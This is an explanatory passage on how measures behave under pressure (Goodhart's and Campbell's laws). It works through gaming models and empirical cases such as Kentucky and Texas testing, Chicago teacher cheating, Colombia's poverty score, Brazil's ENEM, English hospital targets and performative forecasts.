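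The 2019 paper also describes an externality, a harm that one user of a score imposes on others. Suppose a bank uses a credit score with a weight of 0.5, and k = 1, so the informativeness is 0.80. A landlord then starts using the same score, also with a weight of 0.5, and borrowers care equally about both decisions. Each extra point is now worth twice as much to a borrower, so the combined weight is 1 and the informativeness falls to 0.50 for both users. The landlord is better off because it had no information before. The bank is worse off although it has changed nothing, and the landlord has no reason to take the bank's loss into account.

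People game a measure because its results have consequences for them. A researcher who studies old, anonymous credit records gives borrowers no added reason to game their scores, because none of them gains or loses by what she finds. But a score's reliability for one user is weak evidence that it will stay reliable once others start to act on it.

### When higher stakes make a score more informative

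All this assumes that the decision-maker wants to know the natural level, but a university may want to know something else. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, note that what the models call gaming ability could include work ethic or the capacity to learn new material. After the stakes of the Brazilian exam they studied rose, the exam became a better predictor of how students did at university. In a 2023 version of the paper, they observed that the models do not specify whether gaming ability matters for success.

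The same arithmetic shows how much this can change the result. Let q and g be uncorrelated with equal variances, let m = 1, and suppose that a university cares equally about q and g. The score then explains 0.50 of the variation in what the university wants to know at w = 0, 0.90 at w = 0.5, and all of it at w = 1, because preparation is now part of the evidence. The reversal is much weaker if gaming ability is only a small part of what the university values. If the university weights g at one-fifth and q at four-fifths, the figures are 0.94, 0.95 and 0.74, so a little pressure does no harm but a lot still makes the score less informative.

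A score may also be inaccurate when the stakes are low, because people don't try. The model excludes this possibility by setting a score with no stakes exactly equal to q. Pupils who sit a test that has no consequences for them may guess or give up halfway, and Reyes and colleagues cite research showing that effort and motivation affect performance on demanding mental tasks. Low effort makes scores less informative when some pupils try and others don't, for reasons unrelated to what they know. If everyone slacks off equally, the scores remain as informative as before, just as they do under equal inflation.

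Adding this to the model makes the score most informative at intermediate stakes. In an invented example with k = 1, careless answers add variance equal to that of q when w = 0, a tenth of that when w = 0.5, and none when w = 1. The informativeness is then 0.50 at w = 0, 0.74 at w = 0.5 and 0.50 at w = 1. The best level of stakes depends on how quickly effort and gaming each increase as the stakes rise, which cannot be determined from theory alone.

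Uneven effort can be informative, though. Pupils who work hard on a test that brings them no reward may be the conscientious ones, whom a university might be glad to identify. In that case, a low-stakes score carries some of the same information about character that Reyes and colleagues think a high-stakes score may carry.

### Conditions to check

To find out which case a measure falls into, an evaluator needs a second reading of the same quality that the parties have no reason to inflate. A measure can fail some of the conditions below and still be useful, but it is more likely to stay informative under pressure if:

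- It was a good guide to quality before anything depended on it. Removing the gaming cannot add information that the natural levels never had.
- Everyone can raise the number by about the same amount. A trick that is free and well known may do little harm even if it adds many points, whereas expensive coaching helps only those who can pay.
- Where some parties can raise it more cheaply than others, they are the better ones, and this holds all the way up the scale.
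- The parties differ much more in quality than in how much they game. This has to be true of the group that the decision-maker is actually choosing from, which may be a shortlist.
- Few of them are close to the maximum score.
- The decision depends only on their order, or the decision-maker knows roughly how far the average has risen.
- The total reward for a higher score is modest, counting every user whose decisions the parties care about.
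- Enough depends on the score that people make a serious attempt, if the measure is one that requires effort.
- Whatever makes a party good at gaming is something the decision-maker wants anyway. If it is, unequal gaming matters less, and higher stakes may even help.

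## What happened to real measures when the stakes rose?

In the 1990s, schools in Kentucky and Texas faced consequences for their pupils' scores on a state test. Samples of pupils in both states also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that brought their schools no money or punishment. Researchers compared results on the two tests to look for score inflation, the part of a rise in scores that does not come from pupils knowing more. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) treated score inflation as a question of generalisation, meaning whether a gain on one test carries over to another.

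Suppose a state's reading scores rise by 0.5 standard deviations on its own test and by 0.1 on NAEP. (The standard deviation measures how spread out pupils' scores are, and gives a common unit for different tests.) If pupils had become better readers in general, most of the gain should have appeared on NAEP too. Only a fifth of it did, so as much as four-fifths may be inflation. Some of the difference could be real learning, because the state test may cover material that NAEP leaves out. Pupils may also try less hard on a test that doesn't count, but this doesn't affect the gain between two years if their effort is the same in both.

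Comparing a state's test scores with its NAEP scores shows only how much the state's average was inflated. NAEP tests only a sample of pupils, so it cannot show which schools inflated their scores most. If all schools inflated their scores equally, their ranking would not change. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a state exaggerated its progress than that it ranked its schools wrongly.

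### Kentucky and Texas

Kentucky's test was the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System, or KIRIS. According to *Kentucky's Assessment Program*, by the campaign group FairTest, the state paid schools for gains and could take over a school whose scores fell or repeatedly failed to rise. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported that by December 1997 scores had risen in every subject and at every level of schooling, with the largest gains in reading and mathematics.

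Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, found that teachers credited the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. Most schools probably became more familiar with the new test, which could raise the average without changing the ranking much. Preparation is more likely to differ from school to school.

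In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined how much of the improvement in KIRIS scores was real. Stephen Klein and colleagues later cited their work in RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000) as part of the evidence that high-stakes testing can distort scores. Kentucky's lawmakers had also heard doubts about KIRIS. Education Week (1998) described a draft report whose authors said they would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" unless the state changed the system. They did not recommend abolishing the test, but under their proposal teachers would have waited at least two years for the promised money.

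Scores on the national test, NAEP, can also mislead, even if no school has a reason to inflate them. Kentucky's average in fourth-grade reading rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, a statistically significant gain. The researcher Lauress Wise pointed out that, over the same period, the share of pupils whom schools left out because of a disability or limited English rose from 3.9% to 8.9%. If the additional 5% would have scored 40 points below the average (a hypothetical figure), leaving them out raised the average by about 2 points. The remaining gain of just under 4 points would no longer have been statistically significant.

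Every fourth-grader in Kentucky took KIRIS, so its scores could show how the missing pupils compared with the others. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that this check found the NAEP gain to be as large as first reported. Schools had reason to inflate KIRIS scores, but the check used them only to compare pupils within one year, and inflated scores can still be used for that. Some of Kentucky's progress in reading was therefore real, although this doesn't show that KIRIS measured the amount correctly.

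In Texas, Klein and colleagues found only small gains on NAEP, similar to the national gains, while scores on the state's own test were "soaring". Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* contrasts their paper with an earlier report in which another RAND team, led by David Grissmer, had praised the state's gains on NAEP. The later paper came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate, so the disagreement attracted interest outside academia. But the two teams were partly answering different questions, since Texas could have improved faster than most states on NAEP and still have improved much less than its own test indicated.

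### Cheating in Chicago

A teacher can raise scores without coaching pupils by altering their answer sheets. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt developed a way to detect this from the scores and answers alone. According to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, they used results from the Iowa standardised tests for pupils in grades 3 to 7 of Chicago's public schools.

They look for two signs of cheating in the same classroom. One is an unexpected fluctuation in scores, such as a large rise that disappears when the pupils move to another teacher. The other is a suspicious pattern of answers, such as the same run of correct answers on many pupils' sheets. A good teacher may produce a sudden rise, and pupils may give the same answers because they remember a lesson well, but the two signs together are harder to explain innocently.

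Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. Relatively small changes in incentives strongly affected how often it happened. According to a summary by the National Council on Teacher Quality (2003), cheating was especially likely in the lowest-performing classrooms.

The harm from cheating depends on how the scores are used. In a hypothetical city, classrooms' honest averages follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Cheating adds 20 points in 5% of classrooms, chosen at random. The reported scores still explain 84% of the variation in honest averages, which most users would consider excellent. But if the city gives a prize to every classroom that scores above 70, just over half of the prizes go to classrooms that cheated. If the cheating happened mostly in weak classrooms,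 as it did in Chicago, fewer of the classrooms that cheated would win prizes, but more might escape a penalty for low scores.

### Colombia's poverty score

Colombia used a poverty score to decide who could get subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits. From 1994, municipalities interviewed families in poorer neighbourhoods and scored them from 0 (poorest) to 100 based on housing, utilities, education and household circumstances. Urban families who scored 47 or less qualified. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003.

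Sometime after July 1997 the government gave local officials the formula for the score. From 1998 the records show far more people just below the cut-off of 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over time. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to someone else's, and 97% of them scored below the cut-off.

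National household surveys supplied the second, low-stakes measure, since families had no reason to appear poorer in them than they were. Camacho and Conover applied the same formula to survey answers from 1993, 1997 and 2003 and found no jump at 47. This comparison is tighter than the one between KIRIS and NAEP, because a single formula produced both sets of scores. It also makes the recession of 1999 an unlikely explanation, because a recession lowers scores along the whole scale and would not be expected to leave families just below 47 and none just above.

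The manipulation seems to have been partly political. In the six months before a mayoral election, the jump was larger in municipalities where the race was close, but competition made no such difference earlier in the year or in the same months of the previous year. Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. They acknowledge that the manipulation may have done good if those people were in need. They did not measure how well the score tracked poverty before and after the manipulation.

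The cut-off existed before officials got the formula. Families gradually learned that they needed a low score, not just an interview, so the score came to matter more to them. But the sudden change in 1998 followed the release of the formula, which made the score easier to manipulate. A measure can therefore deteriorate even if the reward attached to it doesn't increase.

### When lenders resold their loans

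A prediction can also fail when every figure it uses is accurate. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) examines securitised subprime mortgages issued in the United States between 1997 and 2006. These were loans to borrowers with weak credit, which lenders had bundled together and sold to investors. The investors saw only what lenders reported, such as a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A lender could learn more by talking to the borrower, but it had little to gain from doing so if it was going to sell the loan.

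In another invented example, half of the applicants with a credit score of 620 have secure jobs and default 10% of the time. The other half expect to lose their jobs and default 30% of the time. A lender that keeps its loans asks about work and rejects the second group, so a model fitted to its records predicts a 10% default rate for a score of 620. If the lender starts selling its loans, it stops asking about work and accepts both groups. The default rate at 620 then rises to 20%, although nobody's credit score has changed.

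Rajan and colleagues found that as securitisation increased, interest rates depended more and more on the reported figures. A default model fitted to loans from the early period, when lenders resold fewer of them, predicted later defaults poorly. It underestimated defaults most among borrowers for whom the unreported information was most valuable. Rajan explained in University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* that "when incentives change, the link between the data and predicted outcomes changes". The economist Robert Lucas had made the same objection, known as the Lucas critique, to models used for government policy.

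Falling house prices also caused defaults, so lenders who stopped asking questions were not to blame for the whole crisis. But a general slump does not explain why interest rates had already come to depend more on the reported figures, and it does not obviously explain the pattern in the model's errors. As with Germany's divorce rate in Campbell's example, the figures remained accurate while their relation to the outcome changed.

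### The Brazilian exam

Reyes and colleagues found the opposite in Brazil. The ENEM, a national exam for pupils finishing high school, began in 1998 as a way to report on schools. In 2009 the government redesigned it so that universities could also use it for admission. Brazil's federal universities, which are free and highly selective, replaced their own entrance exams with the ENEM at different times over the next several years. About four in five of their students come from the state where the university is located, so the stakes for a pupil depended largely on whether the federal universities in her state had switched.

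Reyes and colleagues compared changes in states whose universities had switched with changes over the same years in states whose universities had not, a method called difference-in-differences. They limited the study to 2.5 million final-year pupils at 3,276 schools where many pupils took the exam anyway. Otherwise, the exam's new importance might have changed who took it, and that could have looked like a change in how well the exam worked.

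The gap between rich and poor grew, as critics of such exams would expect. Private-school pupils had scored an average of 1.23 standard deviations higher than public-school pupils. Filling all federal university places through the ENEM, rather than none, widened the gap by 0.11 standard deviations, or 9%. Private-school scores rose, while public-school scores did not change significantly. The gap widened by 0.18 between public schools and private schools that used a curriculum from one of four test-preparation companies.

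But the scores also became better at predicting most of the college outcomes that Reyes and colleagues examined. The table shows the estimated effect of a complete switch. Its last column gives the scores' informativeness, measured as the squared correlation.

| Outcome | Correlation with score at low stakes | Change at high stakes | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled in college (all pupils) | 0.372 | +0.036 | 13.8% → 16.6% |
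| Earned a degree by 2019 (all pupils) | 0.257 | +0.033 | 6.6% → 8.4% |
| Stayed three years (college entrants) | 0.142 | +0.033 | 2.0% → 3.1% |
| Finished within five years (college entrants) | 0.071 | +0.044 | 0.5% → 1.3% |
| Share of credits completed (college entrants) | 0.214 | +0.003 | 4.6% → 4.7% |
| Hourly wage, on a log scale (those with a recorded job) | 0.362 | −0.029 | 13.1% → 11.1% |

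The correlation with finishing on time rose by 62%, but the score still explained only about 1% of the variation. The change for credits was too small to distinguish from zero. The wage results are inconclusive, because Reyes and colleagues could observe wages for only a quarter of the pupils, early in their careers, and the correlation rose when they used wages in reais instead of log wages. Neither result was statistically significant under a stricter test.

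Reyes and colleagues found that the scores became better at predicting whether students would stay and finish, even among students on the same degree programmes. They made this comparison because a high score might predict success simply by getting a pupil into a better university.

### Why preparation helped the prediction

Family wealth is part of the explanation. A wealthy family can pay for exam preparation and later support the student through university, so a score that reflects family wealth more strongly also predicts graduation better. When Reyes and colleagues accounted for family background and whether the school was private, the improvement in predicting who would stay three years shrank by 37%, and the improvement in predicting who would finish within five years shrank by 60%.

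Comparing pupils from the same high school removed more than 80% of the improvement for both of these outcomes. Much of what the scores gained was therefore information about which school a pupil came from, and the scores became only slightly better at telling classmates apart. But for enrolling in college, and for earning a degree among all pupils, comparing classmates removed little more of the improvement than adjusting for family background already had.

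Private schools do not seem to have prepared their pupils mainly by teaching tricks. Tricks should have helped with only a few predictable types of question, but in mathematics the pupils' lead grew in all seven topic areas. It grew most in proportions and interpreting data, two of the topics where a right answer best predicted staying at university. The exam's designers had tried to match it to what schools and universities teach, so preparing for it may have taught pupils something useful.

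Some economic models assume that test preparation cannot make scores more informative. *Gaming a Selective Admissions System* (Lee and Suen, 2021) assumes that every able pupil gets a high score, and that a less able pupil can get one only by paying for tutoring, which teaches nothing. Tutoring in this model can therefore only hide which pupils are able. In Brazil, preparation may have revealed which pupils could learn new material, or taught them material that they needed later.

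Lee and Suen's model helps explain who prepared. In the model, adding places when they are scarce can increase tutoring, because a high score then offers a better chance of admission. Most of Brazil's public-school pupils scored so far below the universities' cut-offs that a few extra points would not have got them in. Many of them therefore had little to gain from preparing, even though the exam officially had the same consequences for everyone. Private-school pupils may also have tried harder on the day, though Reyes and colleagues could not observe effort.

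The Brazilian study also offers little evidence about what happens when a test goes from having no stakes to high stakes. Before the switch, pupils who wanted a place at a federal university were already cramming for the universities' own exams, and Reyes and colleagues think the change mainly redirected this preparation towards the ENEM. If a government attached the same stakes to a test where no such competition existed, pupils might start preparing much more than before, and the effect could be different.

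Even with these limits, the result contradicts the popular form of Goodhart's law, because the ENEM became a somewhat better measure of pupils' prospects at university as it became a target for more of them. The result is compatible with Frankel and Kartik's model if Brazilian pupils' ability to game the exam overlapped with what universities wanted to know about them. The exam was originally meant to measure how well schools teach, and the result does not show that scores became a better guide to that. Private schools appeared to pull further ahead, but some of that lead reflected their choice of which exam to prepare for.

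### Why the results differ

The cases differ in what someone had to do to change the number. A teacher in Chicago could erase and change a pupil's answers, and an official in Colombia who knew the formula and had access to the records could alter a family's score. Neither change made a child more knowledgeable or a family poorer. A Brazilian pupil had to answer more questions correctly on a broad exam that her own school did not mark. Raising a score by teaching useful material harms a measure much less than altering the record does.

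Jacob and Levitt blame incentive systems with bright-line rules, in which a small difference in score has large consequences. Colombia's cut-off fits this explanation, but Brazil's universities have cut-offs too, so a cut-off cannot be enough to make a measure fail. A cut-off is probably more dangerous when the people who record the score also care which side it falls on.

In the mortgage market, lenders could supply loans that looked good on the reported figures and ignore everything else investors cared about. A broad exam leaves less room for this, though no exam covers everything that matters at university.

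The studies also measured different things. The Kentucky and Texas studies compared average gains, the Chicago study counted cheating, and the Colombian study found a jump at a cut-off. Only the mortgage and Brazilian studies compared how well a measure predicted later outcomes before and after incentives changed, and their results conflict. So there is stronger evidence that higher stakes make scores misleading than that they make scores less informative.

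Published studies may overstate how often measures fail when stakes rise, because of how researchers choose their cases. Soaring scores, a cheating scandal or a financial crisis gives them a reason to investigate, but a measure that keeps working seldom attracts attention. Suppose that stakes rise for 100 measures and 20 of them become less informative. If researchers study 16 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 80, then 80% of the published studies will report a failure, although only 20% of the measures failed.

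Failures can also be easier to find than improvements. A jump at 47 is visible in the scores themselves, but Reyes and colleagues had to link exam records to a decade of university records to detect an improvement. They describe their study as the first in the school-testing literature to use such later outcomes to compare high and low stakes directly.

Careful cheating also biases the evidence in the other direction, because it leaves few traces. Jacob and Levitt call their figure a minimum for that reason, and a measure that seems to have held up may only have been manipulated more skilfully. To estimate how often measures fail, researchers would have to choose which ones to study before knowing the results, for example by following every exam whose stakes a government raises over ten years.

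## When does pressure on a measure improve the work it measures?

The evidence from Kentucky, Colombia and Brazil was mostly about whether people could still trust a number when more depended on it. Campbell also claimed that the work behind the number would suffer. The models of gaming described earlier cannot settle that claim, because in them effort inflates the score without changing the quality of the work.

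Suppose a teacher's pay starts to depend on her pupils' scores on a test of basic skills. She might game the test by altering the answer sheets. She might instead replace essays and class discussion with arithmetic drills. The higher scores would then reflect a real improvement in arithmetic, but her pupils would write worse. Or she might work harder or find a better way to teach, and her pupils would learn more without losing anything. Paying for scores may lead to any of these responses, often several at once.

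### Two tasks and one test

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, examined a dispute about paying teachers by test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and wanted a fixed salary instead. In the standard economic model, a worker had only one task, so the model could represent the supporters' view but not the opponents'. Holmstrom and Milgrom added other tasks and assumed that teachers do some of each task even without a bonus.

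In an invented example, a teacher on a fixed salary spends 10 hours a week on basic skills, which the test covers, and 10 on reasoning and writing, which it does not. Each extra hour on basic skills adds one point to the class's score, and the school pays her w for each point. (In the gaming model, w was also the benefit of one more point.) Let x be the hours she adds to basic skills and y the change in her hours on reasoning and writing. The burden of changing her week, in money, is

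cost = ½x² + ½y² + c·x·y

where c is how strongly the two tasks compete for her time and energy. She adjusts her hours until one more hour on either task would cost her as much as it earns. An hour on basic skills earns w and an hour on the other task earns nothing, so

x + c·y = w

y + c·x = 0

The second equation gives y = −c·x, so for every hour she adds to basic skills, she takes c hours away from reasoning and writing. Substituting this into the first equation gives x = w / (1 − c²).

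The table uses c = 0.5 and assumes that an hour on basic skills is worth 6 to the school. The net benefit is the value of the change in her hours minus her burden, which the school must cover in her total pay if it wants to keep her.

| Reward per point (w) | Hours on basic skills | Hours on reasoning and writing | Net benefit if an untested hour is worth 6 | Net benefit if it is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
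| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | 6 | −6 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 0 | −24 |

If the school pays her the full value of an hour on basic skills, it gains nothing, even when the two tasks matter equally. To find the best reward, write v₁ for the value of an hour on basic skills and v₂ for the value of an untested hour. Then

net benefit = v₁·x + v₂·y − cost = (v₁ − c·v₂)·x − ½(1 − c²)·x²

This is largest when (1 − c²)·x = v₁ − c·v₂. The left-hand side equals w, so

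best reward = v₁ − c·v₂

An extra hour on basic skills is worth v₁, but it displaces c hours of untested work worth v₂ each, so the best reward is v₁ − cv₂. If c is 0.5 and both values are 6, the best reward is 3. If an untested hour is worth 12 instead, the best reward is zero, and in that case the opponents of test-based pay are right.

A more accurate test would not remove this deduction, which comes from the task that the school cannot measure. The formula above already assumes a test without error. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's full formula, chance errors in the score lower the reward further, because a teacher who dislikes risk wants compensation for an unpredictable income.

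The result also depends on the two tasks competing with each other. If writing is easier to teach to pupils who read fluently, c is negative, and rewarding basic skills helps the untested work too. At c = −0.5, with both values at 6, the best reward rises to 9.

At the other extreme, the worker cares only about her total hours, not how she divides them between tasks. Any reward for one task then makes her abandon the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why contracts for home renovation seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common. With a bonus, the builder would hurry at the expense of care and attention to detail, which the owner cannot easily specify in a contract. Commercial buyers can set and check standards of quality, and their contracts often do reward punctuality.

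An employer can also separate the tasks. If one teacher taught basic skills and another taught reasoning and writing, the school could reward the first for test scores without tempting anyone to neglect reasoning and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support for the theory in the fast-food business. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of chain-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. A manager paid by sales might let the restaurant run down, but a franchisee who did so would bear the loss. The pattern fits the theory, though it does not show that bonuses would have damaged the restaurants.

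### Making honest work the cheapest way to score

In the example, the teacher can raise scores only by teaching. But Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who raised them in 1989 by passing answers to her class. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, the computer scientists Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) asked when a scoring rule can make people choose honest work even though they could cheat.

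In their main example, a teacher sees only a student's test and homework marks and decides how much each counts towards the grade. The student has a fixed amount of time. Studying raises both marks, cheating on the test raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one of them. If the grade depends on the test alone, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the grade and an hour of studying adds only 2. If the marks count equally, an hour of studying still adds 2 points, but an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. With these numbers, studying raises the grade fastest whenever the test's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, even though it is not the fastest way to raise either mark.

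No weights would work if cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour. The student could match an hour of studying with 24 minutes of each, and use the remaining 12 minutes to raise the marks further.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this comparison gives the answer in general. An evaluator can get a student to put all their effort into an activity if and only if no other mix of activities would do at least as well on every mark with less total effort. If the evaluator wants several activities at once, the same condition must hold for every combination of them. If any grading scheme that never penalises better marks can bring about the desired effort, a simple weighted sum of the marks can too. The right weights may depend on how much time the student has, although the condition itself does not.

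This partly answers Ridgway's doubt about Campbell's preference for several indicators over one. Extra indicators help when the same honest work raises all of them and a cheat has to fake each one separately. A second test with the same weakness would add little. No weighting of the marks can encourage an activity that raises none of them, such as reasoning or writing in the teacher's example, because the student gets the same marks without doing it.

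The evaluator has to know how much each kind of effort raises each mark, which a teacher may know roughly and a government often does not. The students must also understand the rule and respond to it in the best way. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes part of this by allowing that people may not fully know the rule or how their actions affect it. Much machine learning research has avoided the problem by treating every response as gaming. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) reviews newer work that separates causal features, which change a person's real qualifications when they change, from proxies, which do not. Studying more might make an applicant a better student, but moving to a school where she ranks higher in her class need not.

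### Targets in the English health service

From 2001 the British government published yearly star ratings for the trusts that run England's public hospitals and ambulance services. Each rating combined about 50 targets and indicators, but a few key targets mattered most. Managers of poorly rated trusts risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called the system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning. They also compared the official successes with what auditors, inspectors and patients had reported.

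| Target | Official figures | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency departments: patients leave within four hours | Share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | In 2004–05 the official share within four hours was 96%, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported this |
| Ambulances: 75% of life-threatening calls reached within 8 minutes | Some trusts managed only 40% in 1999–2000; the worst reached nearly 70% by the end of 2002–03 | A third of trusts had "corrected" response times |
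| Planned hospital admissions: maximum wait of 12 months by March 2003 | Almost nobody waited longer, compared with 10% of patients on the list in Scotland | Auditors found deliberate misreporting at 3 of 41 trusts |

Where staff had altered ambulance times, the records showed a spike at eight minutes and suspiciously few calls just after it. Other responses changed what happened to patients. The four-hour clock started only when patients entered the emergency department, so some hospitals kept them waiting in ambulances outside until staff could be sure of seeing them in time. Others brought in extra staff, which helped patients, but only while the government was measuring.

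In the worst case, a major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, much as the teacher drops the untested subject. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and Bevan and Hood thought the true number was probably higher.

They concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was real. Nobody had systematically audited the figures, and most evidence of gaming had come to light by chance. But patient surveys do suggest some improvement. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in an emergency department rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05, although, if the patients remembered correctly, the official figures greatly overstated performance.

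### The comparison with Scotland

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, tested the target for planned admissions more directly. England and Scotland shared a health policy until 1999, when Scotland gained control of its own. England then cut its maximum wait in yearly steps, from 18 months in 2001 to 6 months at the end of 2005, and punished managers who missed the target. Scotland did not adopt this regime. Propper and colleagues compared how waits changed in the two countries between the late 1990s and the years 2000 to 2004.

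Relative to Scotland, the average wait in England fell by 13 days, and the 90th-percentile wait, which only one patient in ten exceeds, fell by 55 days. Patients with short waits waited about a day longer. English hospitals also admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment, again relative to Scotland, with no detectable cut in emergency admissions or length of stay.

Most of the difference in waiting times came from waits growing longer in Scotland. After allowing for a common trend, the estimates imply that Scotland's average wait rose by about 12 days while England's fell by less than one. At the 90th percentile, Scotland's wait rose by 48 days and England's fell by 7. The result therefore depends on the assumption that English waits would probably have grown too without targets. Propper and colleagues point out that Wales and Northern Ireland, which also had no such regime, followed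 a path like Scotland's. In a companion paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), they found that the size of the effect differed between published and unpublished data, but that England's share of long waits fell relative to Scotland's in both.

They also compared English hospitals that had different shares of patients about to exceed the maximum wait. For each additional percentage point of the waiting list at risk, a hospital admitted about 0.8% more patients, suspended about 1.9% more from the list and removed about 2.7% more. Suspended and removed patients did not count towards the target. A suspension can be legitimate, for instance if a patient is not yet well enough for surgery, but that would not explain why suspensions rose with the pressure on managers.

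England's death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland's, and by 2.1 points among emergency heart-attack patients. The waiting-time target probably did not cause the fall, since English hospitals under more pressure did not have lower death rates. They did not have higher ones either, which is some evidence that the extra admissions did not make care less safe.

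### How far the two accounts agree

The studies seem to conflict partly because they covered different work. Propper and colleagues did not examine ambulances, emergency-department waits or eye clinics, where Bevan and Hood found some of the clearest gaming and harm. Both studies found manipulation of the waiting lists for planned admissions, but the known cases were few compared with the size of the service. One audit found that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted nearly 6,000 patient records, whereas England recorded about 6.4 million planned and elective hospital episodes in 2003–04 alone. Three of those trusts had been adjusting records for three years or more by 2001, so star ratings cannot have started the practice.

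Propper and colleagues also used a measure that was harder to manipulate than the official one. They counted the days from the decision to admit a patient to the admission itself, so a temporary suspension should not have shortened the recorded wait. But their data would omit patients whom the hospital removed permanently, and they acknowledge that these patients may never have been treated. Death rates also miss some harm, since 25 people could lose their sight without adding a death to the figures.

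Ambulance times bunched at the limit and waits for surgery did not, perhaps because only the surgery limit changed. A trust could report seven minutes and fifty-nine seconds every year and still meet the eight-minute ambulance target, but a hospital that left patients waiting just under 12 months would have missed its target as soon as the limit fell to 9.

The remaining disagreement is about how much harm went unrecorded, which neither study can settle. England was also spending more on health in these years. Propper and colleagues found that the effect on waiting times remained after allowing for spending and staff, but thought hospitals could reorganise more easily when money was plentiful. The same targets might have produced less treatment and more manipulation in a health service with less money.

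### Testing the two claims separately

For planned admissions, pressure seems to have made the waiting list less accurate while hospitals treated more people. Campbell's first claim, that pressure corrupts the measure, was right there, but his second, that it distorts the work, was wrong on the outcomes that researchers could check. At the eye hospital, his second claim was right but his first may have been wrong, since the figures for new appointments could have been accurate while follow-up patients lost their sight through neglect.

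The two claims therefore need separate evidence. An evaluator can check a measure's accuracy against a second source, such as the patient surveys. To find out whether the work has suffered, the evaluator has to look at what the measure leaves out, such as follow-up appointments or untested subjects. A gap between hospital records and patient surveys does not show whether patients wait longer than they used to. Even when the recorded waiting time is accurate, the hospital may have achieved it by leaving other patients without care.

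## Can a prediction that changes its own outcome still come true?

A hospital's waiting-time figures describe treatment that has already happened. A forecast describes something that has not happened yet, so the people who read it can still make it wrong. The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised this problem in his 1928 thesis on economic forecasting. Suppose an institute that everyone trusts announces a shortage of wheat next year. Farmers sow more wheat, and the shortage never comes. Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off reactions of this kind, and that they would always invalidate it. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, he thought the problem affected predictions about society in general, unlike predictions of natural events. (A forecast of rain has no effect on the rain.)

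One of Morgenstern's illustrations was a chase between Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty. If Moriarty expects Holmes to take the train to Dover, he will try to catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work this out too and wait at the earlier station, in which case Holmes should go on to Dover. The reasoning never ends, and Morgenstern drew pessimistic conclusions from it about what economists could predict.

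### The answer of 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether a forecast could change the course of events and still be right. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts in a paper of the same year. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which people can react to. If ŷ is the public forecast and y is the outcome, a response function R gives the outcome that each possible forecast would produce:

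y = R(ŷ)

A public forecast comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ).

Suppose that 60% of voters would choose candidate A if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to help whoever is behind, which political scientists call the underdog effect. For every 10 points by which the forecast puts A above 50%, A loses 4 points. In percentages,

R(ŷ) = 60 − 0.4·(ŷ − 50) = 80 − 0.4·ŷ

If the pollster publishes her private prediction of 60%, A will get 56%. If she publishes 56%, A will get 57.6%. But if she publishes 57.1%, A will get 57.1%. Voters still react to this forecast, but it comes true because she has allowed for their reaction. If voters moved towards the leader instead, in a bandwagon effect of the same size, the correct forecast would be 66.7%.

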